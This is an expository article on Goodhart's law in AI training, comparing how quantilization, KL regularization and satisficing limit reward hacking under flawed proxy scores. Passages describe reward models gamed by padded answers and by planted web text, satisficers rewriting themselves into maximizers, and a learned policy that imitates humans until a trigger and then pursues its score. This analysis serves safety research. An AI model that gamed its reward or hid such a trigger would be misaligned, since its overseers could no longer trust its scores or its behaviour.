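# Which Goodhart failures limited optimization reduces, and which it leaves in place

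## Proxies and the four ways they fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical link between a measure and the thing it stands for tends to break once people use the measure for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 in a remark about monetary policy. AI researchers adopted it because so much of AI training depends on measures that stand in for what developers want. Nobody can fully specify what makes an answer helpful or a plan safe, so developers settle for a measure that a computer can calculate and have the computer increase it.

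The goal, V, is what the designer wants, and nobody can measure it directly. The proxy, U, is the number used in its place. The error is X = U − V.

### The original law and its use in AI

The British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to monetary policy in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries could not control inflation directly, so they began to set targets for the quantity of money. Each picked the monetary total that had so far tracked national income most steadily. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the totals that central banks had chosen as targets. This prompted Goodhart's remark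 at a conference in Sydney that year that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart meant it more or less as a joke and was surprised when people began to use it seriously.

In the monetary case, the link broke largely because people reacted. McIntyre (2000) explains that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, and a target set for the old types then captures less of the financial activity. In Goodhart's account, the authorities also contribute, because once they have announced a target, they have a reason to ignore manipulation they notice so that they can report success.

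The best-known version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, wrote this in a 1997 article about the auditing of universities. AI researchers usually quote this version, which doesn't mention money or anyone's reaction.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem in language models, also quotes it. In the standard set-up it describes, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer and gives every new answer a single score. Training then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. Early in training, high scores go with real quality. Later, strong optimization pushes the model toward kinds of output that the reward model saw little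 of, where superficial features dominate the score. This link between score and quality can break without any banker reacting or the reward model changing, because a strong enough search finds outputs whose scores don't match their quality.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model with a proxy that depended on surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 scorings, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while a separate measure of true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Training pushed the surface features so far that the answers reached the length limit. By the true measure, the model didn't get better or noticeably worse, so training improved only the proxy. Goodhart's law covers both this outcome and a fall in quality, and the two call for different remedies.

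### A thousand drafts and a score

Suppose someone asks an AI system which household filters remove lead from tap water. The system drafts a thousand answers, a learned score ranks them, and the user sees one from near the top. V is how well an answer serves the person with the tap. U is the score. If a draft deserves a 6 and scores a 9, its error is 3. (Wang and colleagues define their "proxy gap" the other way round, as goal minus proxy, so the signs flip.)

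A scorer's errors, however large, change the ranking only when they differ enough from draft to draft. If the scorer overrated every draft by exactly 3 points, the best draft would still come first. Wang and colleagues therefore call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true ordering of outputs.

How much trouble a proxy causes depends on optimization strength, meaning how far selection moves the system away from what it would have produced anyway. The base distribution is the spread of drafts the untuned system writes. Showing the user a random draft applies no optimization. Picking at random among the ten best of the thousand drafts keeps a fraction q = 0.01 of the base distribution, and the strength, measured as 1/q, is 100. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the same measure, with pressure growing as the selected top fraction shrinks toward zero.

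Some methods shift probabilities gradually and have no cut-off, so q is undefined. The usual measure for these is KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, averaged over the outputs the system now gives. Each of the ten best drafts has become 100 times likelier, so the divergence in that example is ln 100, or about 4.6.

### The four failures

Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2017 that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of each. Garrabrant's running example was basketball, where height can serve as a proxy for ability because tall people tend to be better at the game.

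Regressional failure is the mildest of the four and the hardest to escape. It occurs when the proxy U equals the goal V plus random noise X. Selecting for high U selects partly for high noise, so the goal predictably falls short of what the score suggested. Height is a proxy for basketball ability, for example, but the best player on the court may be only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably play worse. Among the thousand drafts, the scorer gives slightly different numbers to equally good answers because of accidents of phrasing, so the top draft is likely to be both good and lucky. The wider the spread of the noise, the more luck contributes to the top score. If quality and noise follow independent bell curves of the same width, a draft that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. A higher score still means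 a better draft in expectation. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of measure avoids this effect, since any inexact measure diverges from the goal in the tail.

Extremal failure happens when optimization reaches a region where the proxy and the goal are no longer related as they were where somebody checked. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and whatever links height to basketball among ordinary people did not apply to him. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the error is one constant when U is at or below some point a, and a different constant above it. You could not detect the jump from data below a, however much you had. In the drafting system, suppose the scorer learned from answers of 100 to 500 words, and a few of the thousand drafts run to 5,000. If the score keeps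 rising with length, a rambling 5,000-word draft gets the highest score.

Scorers do encounter texts unlike their training data. *LongRM* (2025) cites two existing reward models whose developers built them on language models that can read very long inputs but never trained them on such inputs. An unfamiliar length doesn't necessarily make a score unreliable, though. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) divided training answers into four groups by length, trained scorers on each group, and tested them all on long answers. Scorers that output a number directly did about equally well whatever length they had trained on, while scorers that write out a verdict tended to do better after training on longer texts. The result for the first kind is only somewhat reassuring, because it is easier to be accurate on a fixed set of test answers than on answers that a search has selected for their high scores.

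Causal failure can occur well inside the familiar range. Suppose length and quality were correlated in the training data only because knowledgeable people wrote longer and better answers. A scorer that learns to reward length has found a real correlation, but padding an answer adds no knowledge. In general, if V causes U, or something else causes both, then raising U by a route that bypasses V leaves V unchanged. In Garrabrant's basketball example, which swaps the roles of goal and proxy, a person who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball.

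*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in training data, so a scorer can easily learn to use length as a proxy for quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by having a language model lengthen correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477 while keeping them correct. An older scorer did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones at their normal length, but it preferred the correct ones at a high rate once they were padded, so it was responding to the padding. Several newer scorers marked verbose answers down, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one, because their developers had overcorrected when curating the training data to remove the preference for length. The scorer in the water-filter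 example is therefore of the older type. With a newer one, the same failure could produce answers too short to be useful.

Adversarial failure involves another agent, whose goal, W, differs from the designer's. The agent knows that the designer selects on U, and arranges for the cases with high U to also have high W. Aspiring players, for example, may lie about their height. Or suppose the drafting system reads web pages before it writes. A filter manufacturer works out what sort of text scores well, perhaps a confident tone and a tidy comparison table, and plants a passage of that sort on its site, recommending its own product. Drafts that borrow the passage rise to the top of the ranking, so choosing the top drafts promotes the manufacturer's filters. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent favours states in which the product of W and X is high, so that its goal and the designer's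 scoring error occur together. When the designer later selects for U = V + X, the selection favours high X and, with it, high W. The agent's rule need not serve its goal until then, because it relies on the designer's selection to raise W.

### Selection, intervention and other agents

Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, the optimizer, which they call the regulator, only sets a threshold c and permits every state whose proxy value is at least c, without changing the states themselves. This can select for noise in the proxy, which is regressional failure, or for states where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, which is extremal failure.

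Causal failure requires an intervention, an act that changes the proxy rather than choosing among cases where it is already high. Garrabrant's test is whether the failure would disappear if the designer only sampled a case with a high proxy. For example, someone who wants a tall companion can sensibly look in a basketball club, because people who already play well are often tall. Ranking finished drafts is selection, while telling the system to write longer ones is intervention. Retraining the system on the score is arguably intervention too, since it changes how the drafts are produced.

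The running example shows that this line is not sharp. The people who wrote the training data differed in how much they knew, but the thousand drafts all come from one system, which knows roughly the same amount each time. Length may therefore carry no information about quality among the drafts, even if nobody pads them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's general version of this situation, proxy and goal are uncorrelated once their shared cause takes a fixed value. They treat selection under those conditions as resembling extremal failure, because the circumstances that made the proxy informative have changed. A causal mistake in the scorer can thus do damage through selection alone, though the result is then classed closer to extremal failure than to causal failure.

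Adversarial failure requires a second agent and has no single mechanism of its own. The other agent can add to the noise, steer selection toward unfamiliar cases, or tamper with the proxy directly. Goodhart's bankers are an example of such agents.

For regressional failure, Garrabrant advised still choosing the option with the highest proxy value, and finding a better proxy if possible. For causal failure, the advice was to select without intervening, or to check first that the proxy causes the goal. For adversarial failure, Garrabrant suggested only keeping the proxy secret and, with a warning that this was not a good plan, choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything. Garrabrant recommended optimizing less only for extremal failure, either by quantilization (picking at random from the top fraction of a trusted base distribution) or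 by regularization (in the KL form, penalizing movement away from that distribution). Satisficing, which accepts any option above a set score, is a similar method, but Manheim and Garrabrant use the same threshold rule to produce regressional and extremal failure. Developers who limit optimization rarely get to choose which of the four failures they face, so the effects of these methods on the other three also matter.

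## How quantilization, KL regularization and satisficing limit optimization

Quantilization, KL regularization and satisficing do not always choose the option with the highest score. Their selection rules differ in how much they can increase the probability of a bad option.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. In the example in MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, the base distribution is a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. For the water-filter question, the base distribution is the untuned system's drafts. With q = 0.01, each of the ten best drafts has a 1 in 10 chance of being picked.

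*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule. Let D(a) be the base probability of option a. Options scoring above the cut-off get probability D(a)/q, options below it get zero, and the option at the cut-off gets the remaining probability. No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it always picks the highest-scoring option that the base distribution could have produced. An option with a base probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its score.

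Suppose the highest-scoring of the thousand drafts is the rambling 5,000-word one. A system that always shows the top draft shows the ramble every time. The 1% quantilizer shows it one time in ten, which is still a hundred times its share of the batch. If the top ten drafts are all rambles, the user always gets a ramble, and the quantilizer has kept to its limit, because rambles already made up 1% of what the untuned system wrote. The limit is a multiple of the base rate, so it is only as good as the base distribution. (The same multiple bounds the expected cost of using a quantilizer.)

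The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw a large batch of actions from the base distribution and choose at random among those the proxy ranks highest. Carey instead took recordings of people playing simple computer games, ranked them by the proxy, and trained a network to imitate the top fraction. A network trained this way only approximates the quantilizer's distribution, so it can make some actions more likely than the quantilizer's limit allows.

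### KL regularization

A quantilizer ignores how far apart the scores are, so a draft that barely makes the top ten is as likely to be chosen as the highest-scoring one. Under KL regularization, the size of the gap between two drafts' scores affects their relative chances of being chosen.

Write π₀ for the base distribution and π for the distribution the system ends up with. KL regularization chooses the π that maximizes

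E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[U] is the average proxy score under π. The coefficient β is a price. It is the number of points of average score that the system must gain to justify moving one more unit of KL divergence away from its base. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution:

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(U(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

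At the best π, moving a little probability from one draft to another can't raise the objective, so the marginal return must be the same for every draft. That return is U(x) − β · ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant λ and rearranging, as in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), gives ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) = (U(x) − λ − β)/β. Taking exponentials gives the formula.

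Suppose two drafts start out equally likely, and one scores 9 and the other 6. With β = 3, the higher-scoring draft ends up e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. With β = 1 the ratio is e³, about 20, and with β = 0.5 it is about 400. A large β keeps the system near its base distribution, while a small β brings it close to always choosing the top-scoring output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) places practical training between these extremes, where the system moves far enough from the base distribution to improve behaviour but not so far that the score stops being reliable.

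Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy is to write the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the score measured quality perfectly. The penalty therefore helps keep the output varied, which is a use unrelated to Goodhart's law.

Developers usually approximate the solution by training the system on the score combined with the penalty. Sampling can also approximate it without retraining. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, which generates a random number of drafts and returns the best one. A related method, soft best-of-N, spreads the chance of selection across several high-scoring drafts so that no single overestimated score decides the outcome. The direction of β can differ between papers. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action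 Models* (2026), which applies soft best-of-N to robot control, β = 0 means a uniform choice among the candidates and an infinite β means always taking the top score.

### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people choose. In his account, people aim for a result that would be good enough, called an aspiration level, instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that satisficing is more than a way to approximate maximizing with less computation, because a satisficer's behaviour changes once it reaches the acceptable range. It also shows that a satisficer keeps exploring if its aspiration level is too high. For example, a drafting system with a threshold that no draft can reach would keep drafting forever unless it had some other stopping rule.

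A threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option the system takes. One kind of satisficer draws drafts from the base distribution, discards those below the threshold, and returns the first that passes. Korbak and colleagues call this procedure filtering. It multiplies the probability of every passing draft by the same factor. If the threshold is 7 and 5% of drafts score at least that high, the factor is 20, and the satisficer is exactly a quantilizer with q = 0.05. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same rule to model a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions.

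This satisficer uses the same cut-off score for every question, so q varies, whereas a quantilizer keeps q fixed and lets the cut-off vary. On an easy question, 30% of drafts might pass, so no draft becomes more than about 3.3 times as likely to be chosen. On a hard question, one in a thousand might pass, which raises that limit to 1,000. The satisficer therefore optimizes most strongly when good answers are scarce, which is also when a high score is more likely to be a mistake.

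Another kind of satisficer runs a powerful search and returns the first output it finds above the threshold. The search might repeatedly edit a draft to raise its score until the draft contains text that the untuned system would almost never write. The 1/q limit does not apply to this kind of satisficer, and it can find the same flaw in the scorer that a maximizer would.

Developers of language models have mostly applied thresholds to side conditions. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), the system maximizes a main score, such as helpfulness, while keeping harmlessness above a set level. On one safety dataset, it beat the leading multi-objective method by 22.3% on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4. It satisfices only on harmlessness, so the helpfulness score is still under full optimization pressure. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports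 some evidence that a threshold can be enough for safety. The share of safe responses rose steeply as the safety score approached the threshold, then levelled off at about 90%, so pushing the score higher would gain little. Roughly one response in ten was still unsafe despite a passing score.

### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

A strong-search satisficer that can change its own code might turn itself into a maximizer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that needs its expected score to reach some level. A maximizer would get an expected score at least as high as a satisficer's, so the agent can meet its target by becoming a maximizer. This may well be easier than working out its own strategy.

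A commenter gave an example in which the change is necessary. Sally the Satisficer needs an expected 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. She can reach an expected 9 only by becoming a maximizer, who would turn down the offer and get 10.

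Other commenters replied that Sally could settle on a whole plan before the toss, including the refusal, without changing her code, and that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no need to change. These replies are right, but the danger remains because a threshold rule doesn't penalize maximizing. Quantilizers are better protected because, as MIRI observes, maximizing is often a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If a human would hand a task to a maximizer one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer built on human behaviour does so at most one time in 10,000.

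Some newer designs add a maximum to the satisficer's minimum. The 2024 post *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes an agent that aims for an expected total equal to its target, whereas a satisficer would also accept a higher one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several measures at once, using the example of an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. After every action, the algorithm calculates what the remaining steps must achieve to keep the expected totals in the acceptable range. Many courses of action usually qualify, so the designer can favour cautious ones.

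The guarantee assumes an accurate model of the environment and covers only averages. A drafting system that aims for an average score of 7 could show a draft that scores 10 half the time and one that scores 4 the other half. The 2023 post *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes an earlier version that learned by trial and error, which showed promise on simple choice problems but fell short in more complex settings.

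### A worked comparison

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example. Suppose the drafting system can give only three answers. The good one has a true quality of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.62, the middling one 0.6 and 0.48, and the poor one 0.4 and 0.64. The poor answer therefore has the highest proxy score, slightly above the good one's. Each rule gives the following rounded results.

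| Rule | Good | Middling | Poor | Average true quality | Distance from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 0 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 | 3.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 | 3.9 |
| KL regularization, β = 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| KL regularization, β = 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
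| Satisficer, random draw above 0.6 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Satisficer, search that starts from the highest scores | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 | 3.9 |

The 1% quantilizer does as badly as the maximizer because the poor answer makes up 2% of the base distribution and fills all of the top 1%. The 10% quantilizer and KL regularization with β = 0.01 move about equally far from the base and give similar results. If the scorer's mistake is larger, so that the poor answer's proxy score is 1.0 instead of 0.64, KL regularization with the same β chooses that answer almost every time, but the 10% quantilizer still chooses it 20% of the time because the ranking hasn't changed.

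### Comparing strengths

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural and in bits when they are base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 1% quantilizer's divergence from its base, ln 100 or 4.6 nats, is 6.6 bits. The divergence is smaller when the cut-off falls partway through the probability of a common option, which is why the 10% quantilizer in the table is only 0.85 nats from its base instead of ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

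KL divergence is an average, so two systems equally far from their base distribution can have very different worst cases. A system that follows its base distribution 99% of the time and otherwise writes one particular draft, whose base probability is one in a billion, makes that draft ten million times likelier but is only about 0.15 nats from the base. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is thirty times as far from the base, yet it makes no draft more than 100 times likelier. At β = 1, KL regularization would produce the first system only if the scorer rated that draft about 16 points above the rest. If scores can only run from 0 to 10, no draft can become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times likelier at that β.

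The common practice of drawing n drafts and showing the best one also limits optimization. A draft must be drawn to be shown, so its chance of being shown is at most n times its probability under the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the KL divergence from the base model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, a formula that earlier work had treated as exact. The bound is close when every possible output is unlikely, which is true of long drafts. With two equally likely outputs, however, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, no matter how large n gets.

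For the best of n = 100 drafts, the bound on KL divergence from the base distribution is 3.6 nats, one less than for a 1% quantilizer, although both methods can make an output up to 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The best of 100 drafts falls outside the top 1% of the base distribution about 37% of the time, which lowers the average log-probability ratio that KL divergence measures. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of divergences for best-of-n sampling, from this average to the worst case, where the bound is ln n.

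### Is a quantilizer just a restricted maximizer?

LessWrong's topic page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. In a 2021 post listed on that page, the user itaibn0 argues that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer with a bounded amount of output, and so adds little to the old idea of restricting what an AI system can output.

Suppose that a strategy which takes n bits to describe has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, as it would if coin flips chose each bit of a program. Then a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ and a maximizer with n bits of output can match each other's scores, give or take a constant number of bits. The best n-bit strategy alone makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the base distribution, so the quantilizer can pick only strategies that score at least as well. In the other direction, list random draws from the base distribution in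 a fixed order. About one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so it takes about n bits to give the position of the first such draw, and the maximizer could output that position.

The argument works for scores, but the case for quantilizers depends on probabilities. A restricted maximizer puts all its probability on one strategy, which may be the one with the worst scoring error, while a quantilizer gives that strategy at most 1/q times its base probability. The constant also matters, since ten extra bits change q by a factor of about 1,000.

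How worrying the restricted maximizer is depends on the base distribution. With a 1% quantilizer over drafts, the maximizer has about 7 bits of selection, enough to pick the best of 128 drafts that the untuned system would write anyway. The risk can be greater for a robot whose base distribution is random motor commands. Nearly all such commands leave it twitching on the floor, so q must be very small before the robot does anything useful. By then, commands that encode a short program for drastic action may make up most of the top fraction.

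Learning the base distribution from human behaviour may not avoid this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an idealized learner that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. One such program acts like the human until some event happens for the first time, and from then on pursues the score. Until the event occurs, it predicts the human's actions as well as a program that always imitates the human, so past data can't favour one over the other. It is longer only by the code needed to describe the score, the event and a few other details. A policy can therefore achieve a nearly maximal score at a modest KL divergence from the base distribution, even if the humans would never act that way. The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer whose q is smaller than that program's share of the base distribution.

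Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show this failure precisely. When they trained a language model under a KL penalty, the result was bad but not catastrophic. They propose a learner that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody can yet run the ideal version. The program in their argument has to contain a search procedure and a description of the score, which takes far more than the 6.6 bits of KL divergence that a 1% quantilizer uses on one answer. But their KL limit applies to everything an agent does in its lifetime, so the quantilizer's bits add up over many answers.

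## What a limit on optimization can guarantee

A limit on optimization can provide two kinds of guarantee. The first is a cap on harm, which means the limited system does at most a fixed multiple of the damage its base distribution would do. This cap holds whatever the proxy measures. The second is a guarantee of gain, which means the system achieves more of the goal V than its base distribution does. Whether a limit can guarantee gain depends on how the proxy and the goal are related. A system that shows the user a random draft from its base distribution has the tightest possible cap and no gain.

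### The cap for a quantilizer

Let c(a) be a cost of draft a that the score misses, and suppose it is never negative. As before, D(a) is the draft's base probability. Its probability under the quantilizer, Q(a), is at most D(a)/q, so

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = E_D[c] / q.

Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains the false claim that boiling tap water removes lead. Assign that draft a harm of 1,000 and every other draft a harm of zero. The untuned system then has an expected harm of 0.1. A 1% quantilizer can raise the draft's probability to at most 1%, so its expected harm is at most 10, and it reaches 10 only if the scorer ranks the draft in the top 1%. A maximizer whose scorer ranks the draft first outputs it every time, so its expected harm is 1,000.

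Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher average score under the same restriction. If a rule makes some draft more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and all the cost falls on that draft, the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base's, which breaks the cap. So a rule that respects the cap for every cost function must keep each draft's probability at or below 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within those limits by giving the top-scoring draft its full allowance, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

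The result matters most to a designer who knows almost nothing about the cost. A commenter on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* describes a situation where a safe policy is easy to specify, but nothing is known about the cost except that it is never negative. A designer who knew that the dangerous drafts all mention boiling could filter them out and do better than any quantilizer.

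A designer might instead add a bonus for human-like behaviour to the score and always choose the option with the highest total. Carey points out that when there are very many options, this doesn't cap how much an option's probability can increase, because each option has a tiny base probability and the rule makes one of them certain.

### A defence against the worst proxy error

Taylor also read the optimality result as an answer to Goodhart's law. Suppose the designer knows only that the score is wrong by at most k points on average over the base distribution, and wants the best true quality that can be guaranteed against any pattern of errors that fits. The worst pattern never underrates a draft, because that would use up some of the permitted error without doing any damage. It overrates the drafts that the system is most likely to pick. Against this pattern, the best choice is a quantilizer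 for some value of q, or doing nothing if even the best quantilizer can't guarantee a positive result. The guaranteed average quality is

E_Q[U] − k/q.

As q shrinks, the average score rises, but so does the penalty k/q. Suppose the drafts' scores follow a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and the average error is 0.05 points. A random draft has a guaranteed quality of 4.95. The guarantee rises to 5.70 at q = 0.5 and 6.25 at q = 0.1, then falls to 2.67 at q = 0.01. The best q is close to 0.1. At q = 0.01 the quantilizer's cap still holds, but it is so loose that the designer could be better off with a random draft.

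These figures assume that all the scorer's mistakes fall in the worst possible place. A real scorer's mistakes are probably more scattered, in which case the 1% quantilizer would do much better than 2.67. But the designer can't tell from k alone whether the mistakes are scattered.

### What the cap assumes

As with the rambling drafts, the cap is useful only if the base distribution itself has low expected harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked any individual apple. It then raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from.

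The proof also uses the same c(a) on both sides of the inequality, so a draft's cost must not depend on which rule the system follows. This assumption can fail even when no one intends harm. Suppose a few drafts recommend a small supplier that can fill a hundred orders a month. This is good advice if it is given rarely, but if the quantilizer gives it a hundred times as often, most people who follow it will wait months for a filter. An adversary who learns the selection rule and plants text to suit it breaks the same assumption deliberately.

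The remaining assumption is that the cost is never negative. A designer can satisfy it by defining the cost as the harmful part of each draft's effects and ignoring the benefits. The cap on harm is then valid, but it gives no information about the net effect, which is usually what the designer cares about.

### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

Carey examined hidden effects that can be good or bad. In this set-up, true performance is the proxy score plus a hidden effect, and human demonstrations serve as the base distribution. All that is known about the hidden effect is that its average over the demonstrations is at least −k. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will show it in practice.

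If no hidden effect can be better than zero, this is Taylor's case and the quantilizer has the best guarantee. If hidden benefits can be as large as c, the quantilizer's expected hidden effect is at least

−k/q − c · (1 − q)/q,

and no rule that sticks to demonstrated actions can guarantee more at the same strength. The second term is new, and it can be very large. Suppose 1% of drafts talk the reader out of testing the water, with a hidden effect of −100, and another 1% talk the reader into testing it, with a hidden effect of +100. The average is zero, so k = 0. If the scorer likes reassurance, the 1% quantilizer shows a reassuring draft every time, for a hidden effect of −100. The formula only promises that it will be no worse than −9,900. And if both effects were a million instead of a hundred, the average would still be zero.

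The guarantee fails here because good drafts offset bad ones in the average, and the quantilizer can then drop the good ones. Taylor's version measures the size of the errors regardless of sign, so the same example has k = 2 instead of 0 and the guarantee E_Q[U] − k/q still applies. But k may then be large even for a sensible base distribution. MIRI lists this among the quantilizer's weaknesses, saying that it behaves poorly where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

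Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the demonstrations or maximizing the proxy outright, and every quantilizer in between has a weaker guarantee than the better of the two. The limit on harms also limits how much a maximizer can lose, so a designer who accepts the risk may as well maximize the proxy.

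Carey also tried quantilization on three simple computer games, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. In Hopper, the player controls a one-legged robot that should travel far without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. A system trained to maximize this proxy leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers got a better true score than the maximizer in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of human players, the 1% quantilizer did substantially better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In these games, quantilization protected against disaster more reliably than it improved on the human players. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the hidden effect could never be positive, so it did not cover the improvement in Hopper. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, which may explain part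 of the mismatch between theory and results.

### The cap under a KL budget

KL regularization has a cap on harm too, but of a weaker kind. For any cost c and any number λ above zero,

E_π[c] ≤ ( KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln E₀[exp(λc)] ) / λ,

where E₀ is the average over the base distribution π₀. *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, gives a short proof. Define a tilted distribution π_λ in which each draft's probability is proportional to π₀ · exp(λc), so that costlier drafts become likelier. Writing out the definitions gives

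KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ π_λ) + λ · E_π[c] − ln E₀[exp(λc)].

KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the first term on the right and rearranging gives the bound.

When π is the tilted distribution, the dropped term is zero and the bound is exact. *InFlow* (2026), which applies the same formula to energy storage, notes that the tilted distribution also solves a KL-penalized optimization problem. The most harmful system within a given KL budget is therefore a KL-penalized system whose proxy is the harm.

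In the boiling advice example, the dangerous draft has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and a cost of 1,000. If the system is allowed 3 nats of KL divergence, each λ gives a valid bound on the expected cost, but some bounds are tighter than others. At λ = 0.001 the bound is 3,000, which is uninformative because no draft costs more than 1,000. At λ = 0.02 it is about 690. The best choice is λ ≈ 0.0088, which gives about 400. That bound is exact, because a system can show the dangerous draft about 40% of the time and still be only 3 nats from its base.

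If the base distribution produces a behavior 0.01% of the time, a 1% quantilizer produces it at most 1% of the time, even though the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base can be as high as 4.6 nats. To guarantee the same 1% maximum by limiting KL divergence alone, a designer would have to set the limit at about 0.036 nats, less than a hundredth of that.

The scorer also has to be badly wrong for this to happen. A KL-regularized system shows the dangerous draft 40% of the time only if that draft scores about 8.8β points above the others. With a gap of 3β, it shows that draft about 0.2% of the time.

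The bound also needs E₀[exp(λc)] to be finite for some λ, which rules out heavy-tailed costs. The quantilizer's cap needs only a finite average.

The commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* points out that KL regularization gets the highest average score possible for the divergence it uses, but that PPO, a common training algorithm, seems to have difficulty reaching that optimum in practice. A trained system may then be as far from its base distribution as the formula allows, yet have a lower average score than that divergence makes possible.

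### When the first step brings a gain

None of this is a reason to expect a limited optimizer to do better than its base distribution. With KL regularization, whether the first small step away from the base distribution improves or worsens the outcome depends on a single number.

Let t = 1/β, so that t = 0 is the base distribution and a larger t means stronger optimization. The earlier formula for the KL-regularized system then becomes

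π_t(x) = π₀(x) · exp(t · U(x)) / Z(t).

Differentiating with respect to t gives dπ_t(x)/dt = π_t(x) · (U(x) − E_t[U]), so drafts that score above the current average become likelier and the rest become less likely. Multiplying by V(x) and adding up over the drafts gives

d E_t[V] / dt = E_t[V · (U − E_t[U])] = Cov_t(U, V).

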